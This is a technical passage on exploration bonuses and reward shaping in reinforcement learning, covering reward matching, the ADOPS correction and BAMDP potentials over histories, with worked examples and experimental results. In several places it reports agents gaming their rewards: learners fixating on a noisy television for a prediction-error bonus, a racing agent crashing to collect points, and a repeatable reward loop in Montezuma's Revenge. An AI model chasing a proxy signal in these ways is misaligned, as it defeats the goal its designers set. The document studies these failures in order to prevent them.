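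Two visits to the same state can also come with different debts, so the correct Q-values depend on the history as well as the state. A table with one entry for each state and action averages over the debts, so it can misrank actions, as it did for the Sarsa agent with look-back advice. The DoorKey agents had a memory that could in principle track the debt, but the Q-learners in the cliff-walking test had no such memory.

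### The price of paying back late

The penalty that cancels a bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step of delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000.

| Steps until repayment | Penalty with discount 0.99 | Penalty with discount 0.995 | Penalty with discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
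| 1,000 | 23,000 | 150 | 2.7 |
| 4,500 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ | 90 |

When the agent receives the bonus, the discounted value of the 23,000 penalty is exactly −1. But the agent also has to estimate values near the end of the episode, where the penalty is almost at full size and the task reward is perhaps 1. An error of 0.01% in that estimate is larger than the task reward. If the penalty is 10¹⁹, adding 1 to it in ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic leaves it unchanged. Forbes and colleagues found that penalties of this size stopped the agent from learning in Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. In DoorKey with a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty is at most about 25 times the bonus.

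A higher discount factor for the bonuses would shrink the penalties, but it can make the bonuses less useful. Burda and colleagues estimated the values of bonuses and game rewards separately, which allowed a different discount factor for each. With a factor of 0.999 for game rewards, agents did better with 0.99 for bonuses than with 0.999.

Repaying the bonus sooner keeps the penalties small at any discount factor, but it also gives the agent less time to act on the bonus. An agent with exact value estimates would behave as if the bonus didn't exist, because the amount left to repay is the same for every available action. A converted bonus can therefore encourage exploration only until the agent learns to expect the repayment. For this reason, Forbes and colleagues regard late repayment as an advantage. They suggest that in the easier DoorKey setting the agent learned about the repayment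 before it had solved the task, which would explain why it was slower with the converted bonus than with the raw one. The delay has to be long enough for the agent to follow the bonus for a while, but short enough to keep the penalty in proportion to the task reward. Forbes and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the delay, but 10 steps gave the most consistent results in DoorKey.

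## A correction that lets total bonuses depend on actions

Reward matching cancels every exploration bonus in full, so an agent with accurate estimates gains nothing by choosing the more novel of two actions. In their 2025 paper on action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), Forbes and colleagues argue that this makes such methods unsuitable for tasks with long episodes and very rare rewards. Requiring that the total bonus not depend on the agent's actions is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies, but not necessary. A bonus can safely favour some actions over others, provided it never makes a worse action look best.

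In the short conference version of the work, Forbes and colleagues reduce this to two requirements. Every action that is optimal for the task must stay optimal with the bonus, and every other action must stay suboptimal. ADOPS checks each step against a version of these requirements and changes the bonus only if the original bonus would break one of them.

### The correction formula

The method needs separate estimates for task rewards and bonuses. Agents trained with RND usually have both already, because Burda and colleagues estimated the two separately.

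V_E is the estimated task return from the current state if the agent follows its current policy. Q_E is the same estimate if it first takes a particular action. V_I and V_I(s') are the estimated discounted bonuses still to come from the current state and from the next one. If F is the original bonus for the step, the agent receives R + F + F₂, where the correction F₂ is

- min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F − ε) if Q_E < V_E
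- max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F) if Q_E ≥ V_E

and ε is a small positive number.

Both lines compare two expected totals of task rewards and bonuses. The agent expects V_E + V_I from following its current policy and, before any correction, Q_E + F + γV_I(s') from taking the action.

If Q_E is below V_E, the action is worse for the task than what the agent normally does, and its total must be at most V_E + V_I − ε. If the total is already within this limit, the correction is zero. Otherwise, a negative correction lowers the total to the limit. If Q_E is at least V_E, the action's total must be at least V_E + V_I, and a positive correction makes up any shortfall.

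Suppose the agent in the wait-or-finish problem always finishes at once, and waiting carries a bonus of 0.5. Then V_E is 1, Q_E for waiting is 0.9, and both bonus values are 0 because the agent's policy collects no bonuses. With ε = 0.01, the correction for waiting is

1 − 0.9 + 0 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.01 = −0.41.

The total for waiting is now 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.99, slightly below the 1 for finishing immediately. An agent that waits once keeps 0.09 of its bonus, while an agent that finishes immediately gets no bonus, so the total bonus depends on the action. Reward matching would have subtracted the full 0.5, leaving the total for waiting at 0.9.

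### Stable policies

Forbes and colleagues proved that the corrected bonus preserves the set of optimal policies whatever the original bonus was. Episodes don't have to end, and the bonus doesn't have to be future-agnostic. The proof assumes exact values and a training algorithm that settles only on what they call stable policies.

A policy is unstable if, in some state, an alternative action looks at least as good as the usual action under the current policy, and the usual action would look strictly worse than the alternative if the agent switched to the alternative in that state.

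The theorem depends on this assumption because the correction changes with the policy. An agent that always waits has a task value of 0 and collects bonuses worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Finishing is better for the task, so the formula raises the total bonus for finishing to match.

| What the agent usually does | Action | Task Q-value | Bonus | Later bonuses, discounted | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
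| Finish | Finish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finish | Wait | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.99 |
| Wait | Finish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the two actions tie, so it has no incentive to switch. But if it did switch to finishing, waiting would be the worse action, so always waiting is unstable. In practice, a little exploration breaks the tie, because an agent that finishes even occasionally has a task value above zero. Waiting then counts as the worse action, and the formula keeps the total for waiting below the policy's total.

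The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Any suboptimal policy has at least one state where another action has a higher task value than the policy's choice. The correction makes the better action look at least as good as the policy's choice before the agent switches to it, and makes the old action look worse afterwards, so the policy is unstable.

This guarantee differs from ordinary policy invariance because ADOPS gives each policy its own rewards, so shaped returns can't be reliably compared across policies the way they can with a fixed potential. In the table, the agent that always waits has a shaped return of 5 and the agent that always finishes has 1. An algorithm that chose the whole policy with the highest shaped return would choose waiting. The theorem helps only if the algorithm compares actions under its current policy and keeps trying the alternatives.

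The proof also has a small gap where several actions are equally good for the task, because it compares optimal actions only with suboptimal ones. If the agent's usual action earns no bonus and an equally good alternative does, the formula does not change that bonus, so the alternative has the higher total. Either action is still optimal for the task. The conference version starts from an ideal formula that avoids this problem. That formula uses the optimal task values and sets V_I to the largest bonus available to any policy that is optimal for the task.

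Bahrpeyma places ADOPS in the survey's strongest class, methods that preserve the optimum exactly, but notes that the stability requirement is an assumption about the implementation. The label needs this qualification because the shaped returns in the table rank the two policies in the wrong order.

### Bonuses that no suitable potential can produce

Forbes and colleagues also proved that ADOPS allows some bonuses that cannot be written in a potential-based form that preserves optimality. Their example is a bonus equal to the task reward. In the wait-or-finish problem, the bonuses still to come are worth 1 if the agent finishes and 0.9 if it waits first, so reward matching would have to cancel this bonus. ADOPS leaves it unchanged. For waiting, the expression in the formula is 1 − 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 − 0 − 0.01 = 0.19, which is positive, so the correction is zero.

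Ng, Harada and Russell showed that only potential-based bonuses are always safe, but their result concerns a designer who doesn't know the problem. The ADOPS correction contains V_E and Q_E, which depend on the problem's rewards and dynamics, so it doesn't contradict their result.

Suppose a designer used the corrected bonus of 0.09 as a fixed bonus for each wait. This is harmless in the original problem, because finishing is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0.9. If the reward for finishing were only 0.5, the same bonus would make waiting forever the best plan. ADOPS would use the new estimates, 0.5 for the state and 0.45 for waiting, and change its correction to −0.46. Waiting would then total 0.49, again just below the value of finishing.

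Knowledge of the problem can make a correction unnecessary. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes a task in which the agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence of k tokens. In this task, any non-negative bonus based on the observations so far leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the agent gets reward along the way or the discount factor is above (k − 1)/k. An agent that gets more tokens right receives at least as much bonus as one that stops earlier, so the bonus never conflicts with the task.

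Without such a special structure, the claim fails. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) claims to prove that a bonus depending only on the state never changes the optimal policy. The proof correctly splits the return into a task part and a bonus part, but does not account for the bonus part's dependence on which states the policy visits. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for every step that begins in S makes finishing at once worth 1.5 and waiting forever worth 5.

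### Results in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS in Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus. They compared it with the raw bonus, their earlier conversions and a version of PIES, the method that phases advice out during training. They also tested ADOPES, a combination of ADOPS and PIES that multiplies the correction by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so agents start with only the raw bonus.

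They plot the average scores as learning curves and report significance tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Average game score compared with the raw bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 20 | – |
| Repaid on the last step, with or without normalisation | 1 each | Never scored |
| Repaid after 1 step | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
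| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher |

With repayment on the last step, the agents' action probabilities went to extremes almost immediately. Forbes and colleagues attributed this to the enormous final penalty. For reward matching with a fixed delay, they first tried a wide range of delays, with one run for each. Shorter delays were consistently better, so they used a delay of one step in the full comparison. In DoorKey, a delay of 10 steps had given the most consistent results.

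Normalising the bonuses didn't help either, though the two one-step versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). Forbes and colleagues suggest that normalisation is less useful in this game because it counteracts the incentive to prolong episodes. Game rewards are never negative in Montezuma's Revenge, so a longer episode usually brings a higher score.

The PIES agents did well at first. The weight on their bonus fell by 1/15,000 at each training iteration and reached zero halfway through training. As it approached zero, their scores dropped sharply and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can preserve the optimal policy or make good use of the bonus, but struggles to do both. However, they applied the falling weight to the bonus in the reward, whereas PIES as Behboudian and colleagues designed it keeps advice out of the reward. The result is therefore better evidence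 about gradually removing an exploration bonus than about the original PIES.

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than PIES, with p-values below 0.0001, and they also beat the earlier conversions. Their advantage over the raw bonus is less certain. Only ADOPES has a reported significant difference, and its p-value of 0.038 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard adjustment for comparing three versions with the same baseline would require.

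The size of the bonus also complicates the comparison. Forbes and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 1, following the original RND work. The early success of PIES suggested to them that a smaller multiplier would be better, and ADOPS agents did learn faster with half the bonus. But the main comparison doesn't include agents that received half the raw bonus without a correction. Since ADOPS cuts many bonuses, some of its gain could come from giving agents smaller ones.

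The experiment also doesn't isolate what Forbes and colleagues consider the main advantage of ADOPS, that total bonuses can depend on the agent's actions. The earlier conversions have other problems in this game. Taking bonuses back late brings huge penalties, and taking them back after one step leaves the agent little time to follow them. The learning algorithm may add to these problems. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that PPO commonly uses sums of rewards over several steps, in which the intermediate terms of potential-based shaping cancel, and it uses a different algorithm for that reason. Bonuses that the program takes back one step later cancel in the same way. This could have put reward matching at a disadvantage, although the cancellation isn't always complete, since PPO agents in the lava grid did respond to their shaping rewards.

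The scores are also weak evidence of whether ADOPS preserves the optimal policy, because nobody knows the optimal policy for this game, and it may not look like good play. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in the middle room of each level. If an agent carrying a key jumps from the rope and touches the platform with the rolling skull, it loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If an optimal policy for the game's own reward exploits this loop, a method that preserves optimal policies would preserve that one too.

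Bahrpeyma says the earlier conversions failed to outperform unshaped exploration in these tests. But the baseline was the raw RND bonus, which had already raised scores greatly in experiments by Burda and colleagues, so a conversion could score well below it and still be better than no bonus. The evidence for ADOPS also comes from a single game, whereas *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* evaluated several popular bonuses on a set of hard exploration games and the whole Atari suite.

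### When the task estimates are wrong

The correction relies most on the task estimates when they are least reliable. Before an agent has found any reward, accurate estimates of V_E and Q_E would be zero everywhere. No action would then count as worse, so the formula would never reduce a bonus. It would still raise the total of any action that leads to fewer bonuses than usual, so the agent would have less reason to avoid familiar places.

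In practice, the estimates are not exactly zero, and small errors decide which line of the formula applies. Suppose a step into an unexplored room earns a bonus of 0.5, no other bonuses are expected, and the agent estimates V_E at 0.02. The agent keeps the whole bonus if it estimates Q_E for the step at 0.03. If it instead estimates Q_E at 0.01, the correction is 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.5 − 0.01 = −0.5, which cancels the bonus and leaves the agent with no incentive to explore.

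Forbes and colleagues argue that a bounded approximation error keeps the errors in the value estimates bounded, and that training then converges as well as it would without the correction. But a bounded error in the estimates can cause a much larger error in the reward, as it does here. There is a similar risk late in training, because the correction leaves the value of waiting only 0.01 below that of finishing in the wait-or-finish problem. An agent that overestimates the value of waiting by 0.02 will therefore choose to wait. Reward matching keeps the original problem's gap of 0.1.

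Errors in the bonus estimates can also sustain themselves, because the correction depends on those estimates. Suppose an agent that always waits estimates its future bonuses at 8 instead of 5. The correction for waiting is then 8 − 0.9 × 8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the bonus from 0.5 to 0.8. A bonus of 0.8 at every step is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 in total, which matches the mistaken estimate, so the error can persist until the agent tries finishing.

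To deal with unreliable early estimates, ADOPES gives the correction more weight as the estimates improve. But a worse action can still have a higher total than the policy's until the weight is almost 1. In the example with a correction of −0.41, waiting totals 1.4 minus 0.41 times the weight, which is more than finishing totals until the weight passes about 0.98. This happens because even the full correction leaves a worse action only ε below the policy's total, so a slightly smaller correction can leave that action with the higher total.

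Accurate estimates don't fully remove the difficulty, because V_E and Q_E describe the agent's current policy, not the best one. For example, the wait-or-finish problem could have a side room. Entering it takes one step and earns a bonus of 0.5. Inside, the agent can open a chest, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or return to S. Suppose the agent has learned to finish in S and to return to S whenever it is in the room.

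Entering then has a task value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. With the raw bonus it totals 1.31, so the agent would keep entering the room and have many chances to try the chest. ADOPS applies a correction of 1 − 0.81 − 0.5 − 0.01 = −0.32, lowering the total to 0.99. The agent then stays in S and finishes, even though entering and opening the chest is worth 9.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy is unstable. Once the agent is in the room, opening the chest is much better than returning. But the agent has to enter the room to learn this, and the correction has removed its incentive to enter. The ideal formula would leave the bonus in place, since entering is the first step of the optimal plan, but it requires the optimal task values, which the agent can't know until it has found the chest.

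Another way to limit the harm from a bonus is to make it fade when there is nothing left to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested its bonus for improvement in prediction in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents began to earn substantial game rewards within 20 million steps, compared with more than 40 million for the baselines. The bonus declined as the agents ran out of new things to explore, then rose sharply when they reached an unseen region at around 20 million steps. A fixed schedule like the one in the PIES test can't respond like this. However, a fading bonus has no guarantee about the optimal policy while it is still large enough to affect the agent's choices.

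## Exploration bonuses as potentials over what the agent knows

In the side-room example, ADOPS evaluated the step into the room under the agent's current policy. The real value of looking inside depends on what the agent might find and how it would then change its behaviour. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes this part of the problem by including everything the agent has experienced in the state, so that the potential can depend on what the agent knows.

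### Learning as a decision problem

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent doesn't know which task it faces. It starts with a prior probability for each possible task. The state is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities determine the expected reward and the chance of each next state.

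A policy for this enlarged problem assigns an action to every history, as a learning algorithm does. The algorithm with the highest expected return, including reward collected while learning, is Bayes-optimal for the prior.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating earns 21 per step. A nearby bush offers 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and each move between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush and finds food, it stays, which is worth 3,000 from then on. If it finds nothing, it goes back to the weed, which makes that outcome worth about 374. Trying the bush is therefore worth

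−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600,

so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar tries it.

With a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth 105 and trying the bush 100.5, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar now never tries the bush, even in a world where it is full and moving there would be worth 595. So an algorithm can be Bayes-optimal for its prior and never find the task's optimal policy. Lidayan and colleagues add that theoretical work usually requires a guarantee of finding that policy, and that algorithms with this guarantee may explore too much.

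The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal algorithm except in restricted cases. Lidayan and colleagues use the BAMDP to analyse bonuses for other algorithms.

### What a bonus stands in for

Let V*(s, h) be the value of ⟨s, h⟩ under the Bayes-optimal algorithm, and let h₀ be the history before the agent has learned anything. The value splits into two parts:

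V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)].

The first term, the value of opportunity, is the value of the physical state under the prior. The term in brackets, the value of information, is the change in value due to what the agent has learned.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of opportunity for the caterpillar on the weed is 600. Learning that the bush is full would raise the caterpillar's total value to 2,845, so that information would be worth 2,245. Learning that the bush is empty would lower the total value to 420, so that information would be worth −180. Averaged over both outcomes, the information is worth about 62. The definition therefore mixes how useful a discovery is with whether it is good news, so a discovery that saves the caterpillar a wasted trip can have a negative value.

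Many learning algorithms ignore the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing the policy that would be best if their current beliefs never changed. Such a caterpillar values moving to the bush and staying there at −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05 = 280, which is less than the 420 for staying on the weed, so it never checks the bush. Its calculation leaves out the option of returning to the weed, and a bonus for new information can make up for this. Other bonuses correct a poor initial estimate of the value of opportunity, for instance when the designer knows that states near the goal are good but an untrained network's estimates don't reflect this.

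| Bonus | What it signals | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Value of information | Static on a television stays unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing useful |
| Visit counts, random network distillation | Value of information | A television with endless new channels always looks novel |
| Information gain | Value of information | The agent studies details that don't matter for the task |
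| Randomness of actions | Value of information | A robot damages its joints by overextending them |
| Progress to a goal, points | High value of opportunity | An agent in a race crashes to collect points instead of trying to win |
| Penalty for surprise | Low value of opportunity | A driverless taxi avoids Times Square because its adverts are unpredictable |

Some bonuses reflect both parts. Empowerment, for example, equals the variety of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about which action led to a given outcome. The first term rewards the agent for trying things, and the second penalizes it for entering states where it loses control. This would explain why empowered agents in earlier experiments with predators hid in a small corner of the room instead of staying in the middle, where they had the most options.

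The classification is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. In each row, the bonus stops tracking the value it stands in for, but in a realistic task nobody can calculate that value, so nobody can measure the mismatch in advance.

### A potential over histories

Lidayan and colleagues give histories a potential φ and define the bonus as

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

This is the usual shaping formula with a larger state. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) applies the same idea to an agent that searches for the source of a smell. The potential depends on the agent's belief about where the source is and shifts the values of all actions under a given belief by the same amount.

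A simple choice for φ is the number of distinct states the agent has visited. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three states visited so far, the agent earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 for reaching a new state and 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for reaching a familiar one.

| States seen so far | Bonus for a new state | Bonus for a familiar state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −1 |

The bonus for a new state is always 0.9 higher than the bonus for a familiar one, so the incentive to explore doesn't fade. Both bonuses fall because each state already seen reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 on every later step. Discounted to the moment of discovery, these reductions add up to 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which cancels the gain. The methods that subtract bonuses back out do so before the episode ends, whereas here the subtraction continues for as long as the agent keeps acting.

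Information gain can also take this form. The raw bonus is the drop in the agent's uncertainty, measured as the entropy H of its beliefs. Setting φ = −H changes the bonus to H before the step minus γ times H after it. The caterpillar starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bush, which drops to zero when it tries to eat there. The table uses a discount factor of 0.8 and multiplies both bonuses by 20.

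| Plan | No bonus | Raw information gain | Potential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the weed | 105 | 105 | 114.4 |
| Try the bush, then settle on the better plant | 100.5 | 108.0 | 109.9 |

The raw bonus makes trying the bush the better plan, although without the bonus the caterpillar does worse on average by trying it. The potential form adds 9.4 to the value of both plans. A caterpillar that stays on the weed receives this amount gradually, because its uncertainty H stays the same and so each step earns (1 − γ)H.

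### When the learning algorithm is itself being optimised

In meta-learning, an outer process trains a learning algorithm on many tasks drawn from some distribution. If its measure of success includes an exploration bonus, it may produce an algorithm that is good at collecting the bonus rather than at solving the original problem. Lidayan and colleagues proved that when the bonus has the potential form, an algorithm that is optimal with the bonus is always Bayes-optimal for the original problem, and that for any other bonus there is some problem where it is not.

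Sufficiency holds because the potentials telescope along every history, so each algorithm's expected return shifts by the same amount, −φ(h₀). Rewards are evidence about the task and therefore belong to the history, but Lidayan and colleagues add the bonus inside the algorithm and leave it out of the history. The agent knows the bonus formula in advance, so the bonus provides no information about the task and doesn't affect the agent's beliefs.

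Their proof of necessity uses a problem in which a bonus without the potential form does harm. Such a bonus has an excess Δ at some step that later bonuses don't cancel. Suppose Δ is positive, and the agent chooses once between two actions and earns no task reward afterwards. The first action earns Δ/2 more from the task, and the second gets the excess bonus of Δ. With the bonus, the second action is better by Δ/2, so the algorithm that is optimal with the bonus makes the wrong choice for the task. The published construction places this choice at the start of the history and does not spell out the case where the excess appears only later.

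Like other changing potentials, φ also needs a limit on its growth, which the theorem's statement omits. Without such a limit, every bonus that depends on the history has the potential form. The designer can set φ(h₀) = 0 and then define

φ(hₜ) = [F(hₜ) + φ(hₜ₋₁)]/γ,

which reproduces any F exactly. For a bonus of 1 on every step and a discount factor of 0.9, this potential is 1.1 after one step, 2.3 after two and 18.7 after ten. It grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the end term never vanishes and the agent keeps the whole bonus. Lidayan and colleagues write that prediction error can't be a difference between the potentials of successive histories. This is true only if φ has to be bounded.

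With a bounded potential, the guarantee extends to algorithms that are nearly optimal. An algorithm whose shaped return is within ε of the best is also within ε of the best without the bonus. For an algorithm that maximises its return over only the next k steps, the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm is at most

2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)),

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the reward. If both are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 7.0 for ten steps and 0.10 for fifty. Since no return in this case can exceed 10, the bound for ten steps says very little.

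### When an ordinary agent learns one task

Most reinforcement learning agents don't plan over their own future learning. They look for a policy that earns a high return within an episode. The potential of the history carries over to the next episode because the agent keeps what it has learned. Each episode therefore has an end term, and the first guarantee doesn't cover an agent that judges policies one episode at a time.

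For such agents, Lidayan and colleagues also proved that if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε > 0 there is a training step H after which a policy with the highest shaped return is within ε of optimal for the task.

The proof looks at one episode of N steps that starts at training step t. The shaped return is

task return − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ), with n = N.

The start term is the same for all policies, so only the end term can distort the comparison. If the potential is bounded and never falls, then after some step H it has less than ε left to rise along the agent's own training run. From then on, the agent's policy gains less than ε from the end term, and another policy can't lose anything from it because the potential never falls. So if the agent's policy still has the highest shaped return, its task return must be less than ε below the best.

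Invariance in the usual sense is exact and holds from the first step, but this result sets no upper limit on H. A potential between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.05 or more at most twenty times, but the twentieth rise may come after a million episodes. Until then, the agent may prefer raising the potential to earning task reward. H also depends on the training run, and the proof assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest shaped return. The remaining error matters less in a small task. In the wait-or-finish problem, finishing at once beats every other fixed plan by at least 0.1, so only the optimal plan qualifies when ε is below 0.1.

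Using raw information gain as the bonus, without putting it in potential form, has a similar guarantee in the long run. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the values of policies with this bonus converge to their values in the original task as the agent collects more data, provided the prior gives enough weight to models close to the true one.

### The end term inside each episode

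The potential must never fall, or the agent can gain from choosing where to end an episode. Lidayan and colleagues considered using the prediction error itself as φ. This would be safe for meta-learning, but in ordinary learning the error rises when the agent watches the noisy television and falls when it looks away, so the agent could raise its end term in every episode by finishing in front of the screen.

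The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If they don't, even a potential that has stopped changing can distort the agent's incentives. Suppose the agent in the wait-or-finish problem has an uncertainty of 2 that it can't reduce, so φ = −2 throughout, and episodes last at most ten steps. Delay then shrinks the penalty, as it did with the terminal potential of −2 in the earlier example.

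| Plan | Task return | With φ = −2 left at the end | With the end term adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on the first step | 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Finish on the tenth step | 0.39 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Wait for all ten steps | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Without an adjustment, the agent does best by delaying the finish until the last possible step. Lidayan and colleagues give a remedy in a remark after the proof. If an episode ends early, the program immediately gives the agent all the shaping rewards it would have received if the history had stayed unchanged until the time limit. This amounts to multiplying the final potential by γ once for each unused step. With this remedy, every plan gains 1.30 (last column).

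The program could instead set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, as Grześ recommended for potentials over states. By the argument for time-stamped potentials, this would make the invariance exact within every episode. But an agent with accurate estimates would then gain nothing by making discoveries, which is also the drawback of the repayment methods. The leftover end term weakens the guarantee but gives the agent a lasting reason to explore. Lidayan and colleagues did set the final potential to zero in their meta-learning test, where each algorithm gets only ten pulls of slot-machine-like levers, because the algorithm has no later episode in which to use what it has learned.

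Some methods for language models keep the end term. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes agents that play Twenty Questions and receive a reward after each turn equal to the change in log b, where b is the probability they assign to the correct answer. This is an undiscounted potential difference over histories. If b rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the rewards add up to log 50, or about 3.9, whichever questions the agent asked. Because the total depends on the final value of b, the bonus can change which policy is best, though in this game the change should usually help.

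### Experiments with a noisy television and a car

Lidayan and colleagues built a noisy-television task from a row of eight states, S0 to S7. The agent starts in S0, and the only task reward is in S7. Besides moving left or right, the agent can watch television in S1 and S2, which moves it at random to one of those two states. Episodes last eight steps and the discount factor is 0.95. Q-learning agents received a bonus of η/2 times the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. At η = 4 and above, they reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no task reward. However much data the predictor has, it is wrong half the time about which state follows watching, so at η = 4 watching earns an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely.

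They then replaced this bonus with the sum of two shaping rewards. One used a fixed potential over states, equal to the error of a model that never trains. The other used a potential over histories, which measured how much the predictor had improved on a fixed set of transitions. They only let this potential move upwards, halfway towards the best accuracy so far. Over 20 runs, agents with both shaping rewards found the reward in S7 sooner than agents without a bonus and did not get stuck at the television. Each shaping reward also helped on its own.

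The fixed potential was 0 in S0, 1 in S1 to S3 and 3 in S4 to S7. Lidayan and colleagues chose these values by hand to represent unfamiliarity, but the values also guide the agent towards the goal. The result with the history potential alone is therefore better evidence that converting a novelty bonus helps.

In mountain car, Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten random seeds and compared two uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. The raw bonus was four times the current distance on each step. The potential was ten times the largest distance so far, smoothed in the same way and carried over between episodes, with the end term adjusted for length. Whether the raw bonus preserves the optimum depends on its scale. Each step in the standard task gives a reward of −1, so at a scale of four, a car that stays more than 0.25 from the bottom on average gets a positive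 net reward by continuing to swing. Lidayan and colleagues note that the potential version preserves the optimum at any scale. But a larger scale also magnifies every rise in the potential, so the agent may have to train longer before the remaining rises are smaller than a given ε.

### Potentials over beliefs in a planner

An earlier method, from *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015), came closer to the planning that the first guarantee assumes. It gave a potential to each pair of physical state and belief, and its agent searches a tree of possible futures before every move. The agent keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node, uses the upper bounds to decide where to search, and takes the action with the best lower bound.

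Kim and colleagues proved that subtracting the potential from both the initial lower and upper bounds makes the search build exactly the same tree as without shaping. Similarly, Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a learner can cancel a fixed potential through its initial Q-values. Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted the potential from the lower bounds and only a constant from the upper ones. The potential then guides the search without changing which action the agent picks for any given tree.

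The table shows the total reward in the two largest tasks, with 0.1 seconds of computing time per step. The potential is the value function of an optimistic model that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. A flat prior treats all next states alike, while a sparse prior favors models in which each action leads to only a few of them.

| Task | Flat prior, no shaping | Flat prior, shaping | Sparse prior, no shaping | Sparse prior, shaping |
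|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid | 21.4 | 28.2 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Maze with flags | 772 | 937 | 952 | 967 |

Shaping helped most with the less suitable prior, raising the total by 32 per cent in the grid and 21 per cent in the maze. With the sparse prior, it raised the total by 7 per cent in the grid and 2 per cent in the maze. Changing the prior raised the total more than adding the potential did.

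The method recalculates its potential during a run, so the same state-belief pair could receive different values. Kim and colleagues proposed storing each value in a table to prevent this. They left the table out of the experiments to save time, after finding that the program reused stored values in fewer than 10 per cent of lookups. The reported results therefore come from a version that doesn't strictly meet the condition for invariance.

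### What the guarantees protect

A designer can use the first guarantee without knowing the right prior because, whatever the prior, a bounded potential preserves the algorithm that is Bayes-optimal for it. But that algorithm may perform poorly if its prior is wrong, and choosing a helpful potential requires some idea of which information is valuable in the tasks the agent will meet.

Kim and colleagues tested a policy that was Bayes-optimal for a wrong prior. Two levers gave a reward 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and the agents started with priors that had these rates reversed. The strongest prior was equivalent to 100 earlier pulls of each lever. Over 300 pulls, another search method collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal policy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the other method could ignore the prior because its exploration setting had been tuned to the problem.

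The two guarantees can also preserve different behaviour in the same task. With a discount factor of 0.8, the first preserves a policy in which the caterpillar stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush is full. The second concerns the best policy for the caterpillar's actual world, which may be to move to the bush, but it applies only if training finds the policy with the highest shaped return. Neither guarantee covers an algorithm that is still far from optimal, as a deep learning agent is for much of its training. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that a bonus in potential form can still make such an agent behave badly.
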